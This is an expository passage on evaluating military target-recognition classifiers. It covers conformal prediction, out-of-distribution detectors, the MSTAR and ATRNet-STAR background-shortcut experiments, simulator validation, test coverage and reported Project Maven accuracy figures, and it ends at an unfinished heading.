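A recogniser can also indicate uncertainty by giving more than one answer. Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels built to contain the correct one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%, called the coverage.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes split conformal prediction, the most common version of the method, for models that predict numbers. For a classifier, testers can run the finished model on n labelled images it has not seen and score each image by how badly the correct label fitted. A simple score is one minus the probability the model assigned to that label. For 90% coverage, they rank the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 99 images, that is the 90th score.

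With a cut-off of 0.8, the set for a new image includes every label to which the model assigns a probability of at least 20%. If the model assigns 55% to "tank", 30% to "lorry" and 15% to "bus", the user sees "tank or lorry".

The coverage guarantee holds for any model, however bad, and for any distribution of images. It requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning the test images and the new image were equally likely to arrive in any order. IID examples are always exchangeable.

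The guarantee covers only the average over all images. If a tenth of the images show snow, coverage can be 90% even if the sets always include the correct label in clear weather and never include it over snow. A poor model can also reach the target by listing nearly every label, so testers should report the size of the sets as well as their coverage. Stricter targets need more data: for 99% coverage, testers need at least 99 images, because with fewer the method has to include every label. No class in the Dutch vehicle collection has enough test images for its own 99% guarantee.

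The example recogniser's images are not exchangeable with those it will see in service, because the existing images come from ten flights and each new image will come from an eleventh. The army could solve this problem by taking one random image from each flight, provided that the next flight is like another draw from the same series. Ten images are enough for 90% coverage if the cut-off is the worst of the ten scores. This argument fails if the next flight is over a different kind of terrain.

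When the examples aren't exchangeable, Barber and colleagues show that the shortfall in coverage is at most

Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

The sums run over the test images. The distance dᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the statistical behaviour of the whole series would change if test image i and the new image swapped places. The tester assigns each test image i a weight wᵢ, also between 0 and 1, in advance. Ordinary conformal prediction gives every image a weight of 1.

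Suppose the new image shows snow. The 540 clear-weather images are easy to tell from snow images, so each has a dᵢ close to 1. Even if dᵢ is 0 for the 60 snow images, the possible shortfall is 540/601, or about 90 percentage points, which cancels the 90% guarantee. If the tester gives the clear-weather images a weight of 0, the shortfall disappears, but the guarantee then depends on 60 images from one flight and on the assumption that other snow flights resemble it.

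Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version, which compares the scores instead of the images. If the recogniser's scores have the same distribution over snow as over grass, coverage does not fall, however different the landscape looks. But a score depends on the correct label, so testers can check this only with labelled images from snow. *Weighted Conformal Clustering* (2026) notes that scores may tend to be larger after a shift, in which case the sets contain the correct answer less often than intended.

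When conditions change gradually, a tester can give recent examples more weight. Barber and colleagues tried this on records of electricity use in Australia. The ordinary method fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted method stayed close to it. Weighting works if the recent past resembles the near future, as it often does with electricity use. If an opponent changed camouflage overnight, even last week's images would be a poor guide.

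### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Conformal prediction can't help when the correct label is not on the recogniser's list. A model trained on 15 types of vehicle will assign one or more of those 15 labels to a sixteenth type, or to a haystack. Developers therefore often add a detector for out-of-distribution inputs, which are kinds of input that the training data did not represent. The detector scores each image, and the system flags images whose scores fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

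Confidence-based detectors use the model's own output. The last layer of the network produces a number for each label, and the softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their total. Outputs of 4, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2%. The simplest detector uses the highest probability, here 94%, as its score and treats a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Another score, the energy score, is the logarithm of the total used in softmax. If all three outputs drop by 3, the probabilities stay the same but the energy score falls from about 4.1 to 1.1, so it can detect weak evidence across all labels when the probabilities don't show it.

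Distance-based detectors use the features, the numbers that the network calculates from an image just before it scores the labels. Developers record the average features of each class in the training data. The detector then measures the distance from a new image's features to the nearest class average, usually with the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images varied little. A large distance suggests an unfamiliar input.

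Developers usually have few unfamiliar examples, so they can set the threshold using familiar ones. They often choose the value that accepts 95% of familiar images and flags the other 5%. The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR@95) is the share of unfamiliar images that this threshold also accepts, so a lower rate is better. "Positive" here means "accepted as familiar".

The other common measure, AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen familiar image as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

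Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 vehicles are of unfamiliar types and the detector has an FPR@95 of 60%. It flags 40 of the unfamiliar vehicles and 495 of the familiar ones, so only about one in thirteen flagged vehicles is of an unfamiliar type. The threshold can also become unsuitable when conditions change. If developers set it using clear-weather images, familiar vehicles photographed against snow may score so differently that the detector flags far more than one in twenty of them.

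### When detection is possible

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked when a detector trained on familiar examples can recognise unfamiliar ones of kinds that nobody specified. They call detection learnable if some procedure, given enough familiar examples, produces a detector that performs as close as desired to the best of its type, for any unfamiliar inputs within a stated family.

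They prove that no procedure can do this if the family includes every possible kind of input. The main obstacle is that new kinds of input can look the same as familiar ones. For example, the training data might include real launchers but not dummies that look exactly like them from the air. The system should flag such images if most of those in the field show dummies, and accept them if few do. The training images don't show how common the dummies are, so collecting more images of real launchers doesn't help.

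Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection can be unlearnable for ordinary networks if the number of possible inputs is unlimited. Fang and colleagues proved similar results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They also found that, under suitable conditions, detection is learnable if a minimum distance separates the unfamiliar inputs from the familiar ones. Detection may be impossible when the two look alike, and they left open when it could work. They conclude that no single detector should be expected to work everywhere.

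Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are somewhat more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They relax the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may vary from case to case without a fixed limit. Detection then becomes learnable if there is a minimum distance between the two distributions, or if they do not overlap and one of them varies smoothly. A lack of overlap alone is still not enough. They suggest that existing detectors may perform well because real data and the standard benchmarks have such properties.

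A detector of unfamiliar inputs has a good chance of flagging an airliner, which looks very different from any image of a tank. But an opponent's new variant of a known launcher may differ from the original by only a few pixels, and the makers of a dummy vehicle try to make its images overlap with those of the real one. The theory therefore offers the least support for detecting some of the inputs that an army would most like to catch.

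### Whether detectors answer the right question

Confidence-based detectors measure whether the model is unsure which known label to choose, and distance-based detectors measure whether the image has unusual features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measures whether the image comes from a different source than the training data, so both can flag images from the same source and miss images from a different one.

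In one experiment, a network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, because nothing in its training had required features that separate the two. A distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A recogniser that has learned to tell tanks from lorries could treat an unfamiliar self-propelled gun as a tank for the same reason.

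Confidence-based detectors flag some familiar inputs as unfamiliar and accept some unfamiliar ones as familiar. A model is rightly unsure about familiar images that are ambiguous, such as those showing several objects. When Li and colleagues compared such images with unfamiliar ones, AUROC was only about 0.6. Models can also be highly confident about unfamiliar images. Across 14 image models, the average FPR@95 of confidence-based detectors was over 60%, so most of the unfamiliar images passed as familiar. Detection was worse for a language model with 96% accuracy on its own task, with an FPR@95 above 90% on two other sets of text.

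The obvious remedies helped only partly. Larger models trained on more data do better, but even the largest one tested had features that could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Developers can add an "anything else" class and train it on examples. When the examples were cups and skyscrapers, the new class caught bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Developers can also train the model to be unsure about a broad collection of odd images. This improved detection on most of the benchmarks with new classes, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% when familiar objects appeared in altered conditions.

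That last result matters for an army because its recogniser should respond differently to different shifts. It should still label a known tank correctly under snow, but flag a new type of vehicle. A detector that reacts to anything unusual will flag both. Developers should therefore decide which changes the recogniser must handle and which it should report, and testers should measure each separately.

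These experiments used everyday photographs and text. They show that the failures are common, but they don't give a failure rate for radar or drone images. Radar images have different features, and the unfamiliar inputs are other vehicles rather than dogs or striped textures. An army would have to measure the rate with its own sensors, using vehicle types it kept out of the training data.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

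One can accept all of this and still use these detectors. Garov and Chaudhuri describe the simplest response to an unfamiliar input as detecting it and declining to classify it, and they consider existing detectors to do this reasonably well in practice. If the system passes the cases it declines to an analyst, the detector needs no guarantee, as long as it selects images on which the analyst does better than the recogniser.

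The recogniser made 29 errors on the 600 test images. If a detector refers 60 of these images to an analyst, including 15 that the recogniser got wrong, 14 errors remain among the other 540. An analyst who gets 10% of the referred images wrong adds 6 errors, which lowers the total from 29 to 20, but one who gets 30% wrong adds 18, which raises it to 32. Referral reduces the total only if the analyst's error rate on the referred images is below 25%, the recogniser's own rate on them.

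Testers therefore have to measure the analyst's error rate on the referred images. An analyst who gets 3% of images wrong in general may do far worse on these, since fog and camouflage make images hard for people to interpret as well. Testers also need to know how many images are referred per hour and how long each one takes, because an analyst with too many will rush or leave some unexamined.

AUROC measures how well a detector separates familiar from unfamiliar images, not whether referring images reduces errors. A detector with a high AUROC can be of little use if the recogniser would have labelled the unfamiliar images correctly, and one with a mediocre AUROC can be useful if it catches many of the recogniser's mistakes. It is better to compare the total number of errors with and without referral, counted separately for each important condition and type of error. Testers should include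 vehicle types that were not in the training data and fix the threshold beforehand.

The remaining danger is that the system accepts an image but classifies it wrongly. Analysts never see accepted images, so a confident error on a new type of launcher does not appear in the record of referrals. Estimating how often this happens requires labeling a random sample of accepted images from the conditions in which the army is now using the system. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1% are misclassified takes about 300 independent images without an error.

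## Controlled experiments on recorded and simulated imagery

All the example recogniser's snow images came from one flight, so the army can't be sure that snow caused the extra errors. A controlled experiment reduces this kind of doubt by changing one condition and keeping the others as similar as possible. Researchers can do this with recorded images by choosing which ones to train and test on or by blanking out parts of them. With simulated images, they can set the weather themselves.

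### MSTAR and its standard test

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is a set of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the late 1990s. According to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), more than half of all studies of target recognition in SAR images still use it. An airborne radar recorded ten types of military vehicle, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks, from every side at a resolution of 30 centimetres. Each vehicle is at the centre of its image. The vehicles stood on open grass at three sites, but most of the public images come from one of them.

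In the standard test, developers train a classifier on images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal (the depression angle) and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

The small change in angle is one reason for the high scores, and the ground is another. Grass also reflects radar, and its echoes, called clutter, form a grainy pattern around the vehicle. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) notes that all the images of one vehicle type often have the same background, so a network can learn which clutter goes with which vehicle. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) adds that the vehicles' brightness relative to the ground is similar in the training and test sets. A network that has learned the clutter therefore loses little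 accuracy in the standard test.

MSTAR can also no longer serve as unseen test data. *AdaptSAPS*, an Air Force software package that feeds MSTAR images to a recogniser one at a time, came with a warning that none of its data had been withheld from developers.

### Classifiers that recognise the ground

Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using clutter that the training and test images shared. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reviews the experiments that followed. In one, Belloni and colleagues trained a classifier on whole images and then hid parts of the test images. Hiding the vehicle reduced the classifier's accuracy from 98% to 27%, and hiding the clutter reduced it to 33%.

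These figures are hard to interpret because the classifier was trained only on whole images. Some of the fall may come from the unfamiliar look of a partly blank image rather than from the missing information. Shaya therefore blanked out the same area in the training and test images. Setting the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image to zero left only a border 16 pixels wide, yet ConvNeXt, a modern network, still got 73.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing. A smaller hole of 64 × 64 pixels gave almost the same result, which suggests that the clue is spread through the clutter rather than being a trace of the vehicle at the edge of the hole.

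The experiment shows that a network can score fairly high from the clutter alone. It doesn't show that a network trained on whole images relies on the clutter, since the same network scored 98.5% with only the central square visible. To find out, researchers have to use test images in which the vehicle and the clutter point to different classes. Shaya reports that when Geng and colleagues swapped the clutter in MSTAR test images but kept the vehicles the same, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

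Developers have tried to remove the clue by cutting the vehicle out of the image before classifying it, or by training on many slightly different crops. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) points out that the cropping method assumes a fixed and known vehicle size, a difficult assumption for an opponent's vehicle. Others have made new images. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* describes a dataset that uses models of military vehicles, and cites the good MSTAR scores that some methods achieved with the targets hidden.

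MSTAR also has harder tests, in which the viewing angle or the version of a vehicle differs between training and testing. Liu and colleagues say that many methods have reached peak performance on these too. But if a new version of a tank is imaged on the same field as the old one, the background stays the same, so a high score on variants doesn't rule out that a method is using the background to identify the tank.

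### A larger collection with more scenes

Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, a sandy and stony area, and bare soil. Eight people spent six months collecting the images, and 14 labellers and two inspectors needed about four more months to annotate them. The published total is 194,324 images, but Shaya notes that this counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

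Each of the project's main tests changes one condition between training and testing. The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt and of the best of the ten classifiers that Liu and colleagues tried, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

| Difference between training and test images | ConvNeXt | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency | 88.4% | 89.2% |
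| Polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 21.1% | 29.0% |
| Scene | 16.5% | 33.6% |

The random split had about 68,000 training images and the other tests had between 18,000 and 28,000, so some of the losses may come from the smaller training sets. Training-set size can't explain why a change of depression angle reduces performance much more than a change of polarisation, because those two training sets were similar in size.

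The 96% figure also overstates performance. The radar recorded each view in four polarisations. If the researchers assigned each image separately, with a 70% chance of it going into the training set, then about 97% of test images have at least one counterpart in the training set showing the same vehicle from the same pass. The random split would then test the system on near-copies of its training images, much like a random split of video frames.

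Shaya repeated the blanking experiment on this collection, with a square of 80 × 80 pixels around the vehicle:

| Test | Whole image | Square blanked out | Only the square visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% |

(For MSTAR, the square was 96 pixels wide in the third column and 64 in the fourth.) The variety of scenes did not remove the shortcut, because the background was still a good clue whenever training and test images came from the same places. In new scenes the background was misleading, and the network scored eight points higher when most of it was removed.

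But background learning explains only part of the loss. With only the square visible, accuracy still fell from 94.7% in the training scenes to 30.8% in the new ones. One likely cause is that the vehicle's own radar image changes. Liu and colleagues show that buildings can hide a vehicle in their radar shadow and that nearby trees add echoes. Also, about two thirds of the "vehicle only" square is still ground, because the typical vehicle fits in a box of 45 × 45 pixels.

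Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a model that its developers had trained mainly on radar images, about 180,000 of them. It matched ConvNeXt on whole images in the ordinary tests but scored four to six points higher with the vehicle removed. It therefore depended more on the background, which an ordinary test score would not have shown. In new scenes it reached only 16.8%. Shaya suggests that training on radar images taught it to model clutter well, but hasn't tested this explanation. The comparison covers only one radar model and one way of adapting it.

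### Gaps in viewing angle

Adding images from a new angle usually also enlarges the training set, so it is hard to tell whether the new angle or the extra data helped. Shaya separated the two effects by training every network on 230 images per vehicle type, regardless of how many depression angles the images came from. Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% when the gap was 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

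Adding more angles did not help when the number of images stayed fixed. For test images at 45 degrees, training at 30 degrees alone gave 71.0% accuracy, while training at both 15 and 30 degrees gave 63.9%, because half the images came from the less useful angle. When the training and test angles differed by 15 degrees, accuracy ranged from 37% to 73%, so an army couldn't safely use the average loss of accuracy as a general rule. Images taken at the steepest angle were the hardest to classify.

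Shaya's last experiment is closer to an army's usual situation, in which it has images of most vehicles from most angles but lacks a few. Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicle types at depression angles of 15 and 60 degrees, and on another ten types at 15 degrees only. At 60 degrees, the networks correctly identified 68.6% of images of the 30 types but only 9.0% of images of the other ten. When no type had training images at 60 degrees, the figure was 22.4%. Every type had 230 training images in both cases, so including 60-degree images of the 30 types made the other ten harder to recognise at that angle.

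About 98% of the wrong answers named one of the 30 types that had images at 60 degrees, compared with about 75% expected from guessing. The networks had apparently learned to associate steep views with those 30 types. A tester who looked at the average for those types would think the system worked well at that angle.

Shaya proposes sending an image to an analyst when its angle is far from that of the nearest training image of any candidate vehicle. The force already knows the angle from the flight data, so this doesn't require a detector for unfamiliar inputs. The experiment recorded the labels the networks assigned but not their confidence scores, so it does not show whether a confidence threshold would also catch these errors.

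### Simulated images

Nobody can collect images of every vehicle at every angle, and radar images are particularly expensive to collect. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* explains that each collection requires flying a radar on an aircraft, which is probably why the field depended on the MSTAR dataset for so long. Researchers can instead use a three-dimensional computer model of a vehicle to calculate what the radar would record.

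The SAMPLE dataset contains 2,690 images of ten vehicle types and pairs simulated images with measured ones based on MSTAR vehicles. To test how well simulated images work for training, developers can train one classifier on them and another on the measured images, then test both on measured images not used to train either. Because the vehicles and viewing angles match, a difference in accuracy comes mainly from the simulation. Liu and colleagues list three ways simulated radar images differ from measured ones: the background clutter, how the vehicle scatters radar waves, and the speckle, a grainy noise typical of radar.

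The pairs inherit some of MSTAR's limits, including its small range of vehicles. A simulator that reproduces these images well may still render a vehicle under trees inaccurately. Liu and colleagues note that researchers in MSTAR experiments usually imitate an obstruction by setting part of the image to zero, which does not look like a real obstruction.

Simulation is more flexible for ordinary cameras. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) present MDS-A, a set of images from a virtual drone looking straight down on a city. They used the AirSim simulator to create six training sets of 1,000 images each: one in clear weather and five dominated by dust, fog, falling maple leaves, rain or snow. They trained one detector on each set to find pedestrians, vehicles, vegetation and buildings. They then tested each detector on 100 new images from its own condition and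 on three sets of 1,000 images with mixed weather. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Training weather | Same weather | Mixed set 1 | Mixed set 2 | Mixed set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Maple leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
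| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

All six detectors did about equally well in the weather they were trained on, so an ordinary test would not have shown that the clear-weather detector was by far the weakest in mixed weather. Its recall fell from 62% to 14% on the second mixed set.

The five detectors trained on bad-weather sets may have done better than the one trained on the clear set because each bad-weather set also contained low levels of the other effects, while the clear set contained none. The comparison is therefore not enough to conclude that training in any one kind of bad weather prepares a detector for all of them.

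Ngu and colleagues also tried rules that discard suspicious detections, such as a pedestrian who overlaps with a vehicle. For the clear-weather detector on the second mixed set, the rules raised precision from 16% to 54% and lowered recall only from 14% to 13%. Because the rules only discard detections, they couldn't recover objects that the detector had missed.

### Checking the simulator

MDS-A gives good evidence about how these detectors respond to AirSim's snow, but an army wants to know how they respond to real snow, which covers vehicles, hides roads and changes the light. The simulator therefore needs its own validation, a check that it is realistic enough for the decision at hand. Its images must cause the same errors as the real scene, at about the same rate and under the same conditions, but they needn't look right to a person.

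Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, build this check into a safety guarantee for systems that steer by camera. They first use data from one environment to estimate a range for each probability that the vision system misjudges its position. Next they calculate the worst outcome that these ranges allow. Finally, they collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely the true probabilities there are to fall within the old ranges. The result is a two-part statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the model applies here, and if it does, the system is safe at least 95% of the time." They tried the method on a computer-generated navigation task and a simulated car that has to climb a hill, both of which are far removed from operating a military drone.

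To illustrate the last step with a single error rate, suppose simulations suggest that a recogniser gets between 5% and 10% of snow images wrong, and the army then finds six errors when testing it on 40 independent real images. If the army considered every error rate equally likely before the real test, the probability that the true rate lies within the simulated range is now only about 11%. That range is probably too low, although 40 images are too few to give a precise error rate on their own.

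### Combining simulated and real trials

A simulator that gives the wrong error rate can still be useful if its mistakes are consistent. In multi-fidelity testing, evaluators combine results from tests with different degrees of realism (fidelity), typically many cheap simulations and a few expensive field trials. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) recommend treating all the results as one "body of evidence". Their example is a drone system that finds and tracks people and vehicles. They lower the fidelity by blurring the video or using a cheaper drone with a poorer camera, and they compare video-game footage with footage from a war. They ask developers to record how realistic each test was and how its results relate to those of other tests, but they leave the method of combining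 the results to future work.

One standard method uses pairs. Testers run n real trials, reproduce each of them in the simulator, and run a much larger number of other simulated trials drawn from the same mix of situations. They then estimate the real error rate as

error rate in the large simulation + (real error rate in the pairs − simulated error rate in the pairs)

The part in brackets corrects for the simulator's tendency to be too easy or too hard. Suppose the recogniser gets 8% of 10,000 simulated trials wrong, and 100 pairs give these results:

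| | Right in simulation | Wrong in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Right in reality | 84 | 2 |
| Wrong in reality | 6 | 8 |

In the pairs, the real error rate is 14% and the simulated one is 10%. Adding this 4-point difference to 8% gives an estimate of 12%, with a 95% margin of about 5.5 percentage points either way. The 100 real trials alone would give 14%, with a margin of 6.8 points. The army would need about 150 real trials to get the smaller margin without simulation, so the 10,000 simulated trials narrowed the margin about as much as 50 more real ones would have.

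A million more simulations would hardly reduce the margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from the correction, which depends on only 100 pairs. The gain from simulation also depends on whether the system makes errors in the same cases in simulation and in reality. If the error rates were the same but the errors were unrelated, the margin would grow to about 9 points, and the army would do better to ignore the simulation, even though it would be right on average. The correction also applies only to the kinds of situation in the real trials. If none of those trials involved snow, the army has no evidence of how wrong the simulator is over snow.

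### Counting the combinations in a test set

When testers can run only a few real trials, they have to choose them well. Errors often depend on two conditions together, such as a steep viewing angle and partial snow cover on a vehicle. Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible combinations of conditions that a test set contains.

Suppose the army distinguishes three kinds of weather (clear, rain and snow), three angles (shallow, medium and steep) and four vehicle types (tank, launcher, lorry and ambulance). The example recogniser's nine clear-weather flights show all four vehicle types at every angle. The snow flight was at a medium angle and recorded only tanks and lorries.

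| Pair of conditions | Possible | In the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and angle | 9 | 4 |
| Weather and vehicle type | 12 | 6 |
| Angle and vehicle type | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 33 | 22 |

The test set covers 67% of the pairs. The 11 missing pairs include every pair with rain, as well as launchers and ambulances over snow. The test set contains 14 of the 36 combinations of all three conditions, or 39%.

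Twelve well-chosen combinations would cover all 33 pairs. The testers would test each of the 12 combinations of angle and vehicle type once, varying the weather so that every angle and every type appears in all three kinds of weather. This is a third of the work of covering all 36 combinations, and it would still reveal a weakness that depends on only two conditions, provided there are enough images of each pair.

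Coverage measures only whether a pair is present, so "tank over snow" counts as covered even though all the images come from one flight. Coverage also depends on which conditions the testers thought of. In a collection where each of ten vehicle types stood on its own patch of ground, coverage of angle and vehicle type could be 100%. If the testers had included the patch of ground as a condition, they would have found only 10 of the 100 pairs of vehicle type and patch, and could have suspected that a classifier might learn to recognize the ground instead of the vehicle.

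Controlled experiments can count only the conditions that someone has recorded. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) carried out a trial certification of a detector for military and civilian vehicles, and marked the dataset down because some of its records lacked details of lighting or weather.

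### Finding groups of failures automatically

If nobody recorded the conditions, testers can look through the errors for common features, but this is slow. In September 2026, Alblas and colleagues reported trying to speed this up with vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. Such a model can convert an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images with similar content get similar numbers.

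They first ran the classifier under test and recorded which images it misclassified. They then calculated the embedding of each image and subtracted the average embedding for its class, so that what remained would describe the surroundings more than the object. A clustering program sorted the results into groups. They then gave a second model ten images from each group, and it generated a description of up to five words of what those images had in common.

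On 887 test photographs of dogs, the method found nine groups, such as puppies, dogs on furniture and dogs in snow, but left 53% of the images ungrouped. The classifier's accuracy was 90% on all the photographs but only 71% on one group of 14 images, which the model described as having cluttered backgrounds and low resolution. Even if the classifier's true accuracy on such images were 90%, it would score 71% or lower on a group of 14 about 4% of the time. With nine groups of that size, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would score that low. Testers should therefore treat such a result as tentative until they have checked it on new images.

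Alblas and colleagues also altered the dog photographs with artificial snow, rain, motion blur or one of two kinds of black bar, which cut the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 38%. The method sorted all the images into three groups: snow and rain, blur and one kind of bar, and the other kind of bar alone. The descriptions were mostly apt, though one wrongly included "indoor".

The method transferred poorly to military vehicles. On the 289 images from Ukraine, the groups largely matched the three source videos. One group consisted almost entirely of images from the low-quality video, and the classifier got only 44% of that group right, so the method had found a real weakness. But the group's description listed colour, angle and lighting and did not mention the poor quality, and a tester could have found the same group by sorting the images by file name. When the researchers combined three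 military collections, they got 22 groups, most of which contained images from only one collection.

The silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated the groups are, would have given the wrong impression. The best possible score is 1, and the vehicles from Ukraine scored higher (0.83) than the dogs (0.67) even though their groups were less informative. Images from the same video are so similar that they form compact, well-separated groups whether or not the tester learns anything new from them.

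Alblas and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor transfer. Military vehicles are rarer than dogs in vision-language models' training data, and they appear in less varied surroundings, so the model may not separate the vehicle from its background. The experiments can't show how much each reason contributes. The researchers propose subtracting the average for each video instead of each class, and for now they recommend the method as an aid to human analysts.

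### From a known weakness to a failure rate

Because the researchers chose the conditions in all these experiments, the results are convincing evidence about causes. When researchers swap only the background and accuracy changes, the background is responsible, and the experiment measures the size of the effect for that classifier and that swap.

Because researchers choose how often each condition appears in a test, the results are a poor guide to how often a system will fail in war. The clear-weather detector in MDS-A had an F1 score of 0.31, 0.15 or 0.41, depending on which mixture of weather the researchers tested it on, and no one knows which mixture is closest to a future campaign. The dog classifier's 38% also depends on the decision to use mild and severe alterations equally often. To predict a failure rate, an army would also need to know how often each condition occurs where its drones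 fly, and how often an opponent creates it on purpose.

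## Observation of field trials and systems in use

Controlled experiments can show that snow or a new viewing angle causes errors, but not how often a force will encounter either. Field observations cover the weather, terrain and opponents that a system actually encountered, but observers can't control these conditions and often don't know what the system's correct output would have been.

### Accuracy figures for Project Maven

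Most of the publicly available figures concern Project Maven, which now has two main parts. Its computer-vision models find and label objects in drone and satellite images. The Maven Smart System, a software platform from the data company Palantir, shows these detections on a map alongside other intelligence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that users can also compare weapons, order a strike and watch its effects on the same screen. An accuracy figure for the models therefore doesn't measure how often the strikes hit the right target.

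OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* reproduces the opening of a February 2024 Bloomberg feature, which describes a 2020 exercise by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. An AI program picked out an old tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and a rocket destroyed the tank. The exercise showed that the whole chain could work, but one success in one trial is consistent with a success rate as low as 5%.

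The Kyiv Independent relayed Bloomberg's accuracy figures in April 2024. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist, published a history of the programme in 2026. *Point, click, destroy* (2026) and *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), both reviews of her book, contain further figures.

| Setting | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early use in Somalia, from 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
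| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Identifying tanks, reported February 2024 | Soldiers 84%, Maven about 60%, Maven in snow 30% | The Kyiv Independent |
| Ukraine, long after Maven's introduction there | Ten incorrect detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

None of these accounts gives the number of images, how testers chose them or who decided what they really showed. If the 30% for snow came from 20 independent images, the 95% interval would run from 15% to 52%, compared with 24% to 37% for 200 images.

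The task is also unclear. "Correct 60% of the time" could mean that Maven found 60% of the tanks, that 60% of its alarms were right, or that it chose the right label for 60% of the vehicles it was shown. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of the Bloomberg feature, applies the same percentages to "objects", not tanks. Neither summary includes a score for soldiers in snow, or the training and time the soldiers had, which any human baseline has to include. The summaries give too little detail about the comparison to judge whether the system was fit for use.

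The Ukrainian figure is a different measure, the number of incorrect detections per square kilometre. Suppose Maven scans 100 square kilometres that contain 50 real targets. At ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, it raises 1,000 false alarms, so even if it finds every target, fewer than 5% of its alarms are correct. Comparing this figure with the 60% requires knowing how many targets were present.

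A change of background could explain the drop between Afghanistan and the Philippines. People in the Philippines walked in front of thick green jungle, while the Afghan background was dusty and yellow, and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* notes that Maven's training data emphasised deserts. The radar experiments with blanked-out vehicles also showed how much a network can depend on the background. But a move between countries may also change the cameras, the flying height and people's clothing, so the field figures can't show how much of the drop was due to the jungle.

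All these results are historical, and no accuracy figure for Maven as it stood in 2026 appears to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the computer-vision work in 2022. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists "improving the accuracy of our models to meet or exceed human" performance among Maven's achievements. It gives no task or test set for this claim, and the wording could describe either a result or an aim.

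Figures on speed are easier to find than figures on error rates. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The general who championed the work judged it by the efficiency of targeting. A gain in speed does not show whether a cell's error rate has changed.

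### A program that was wrong and confident

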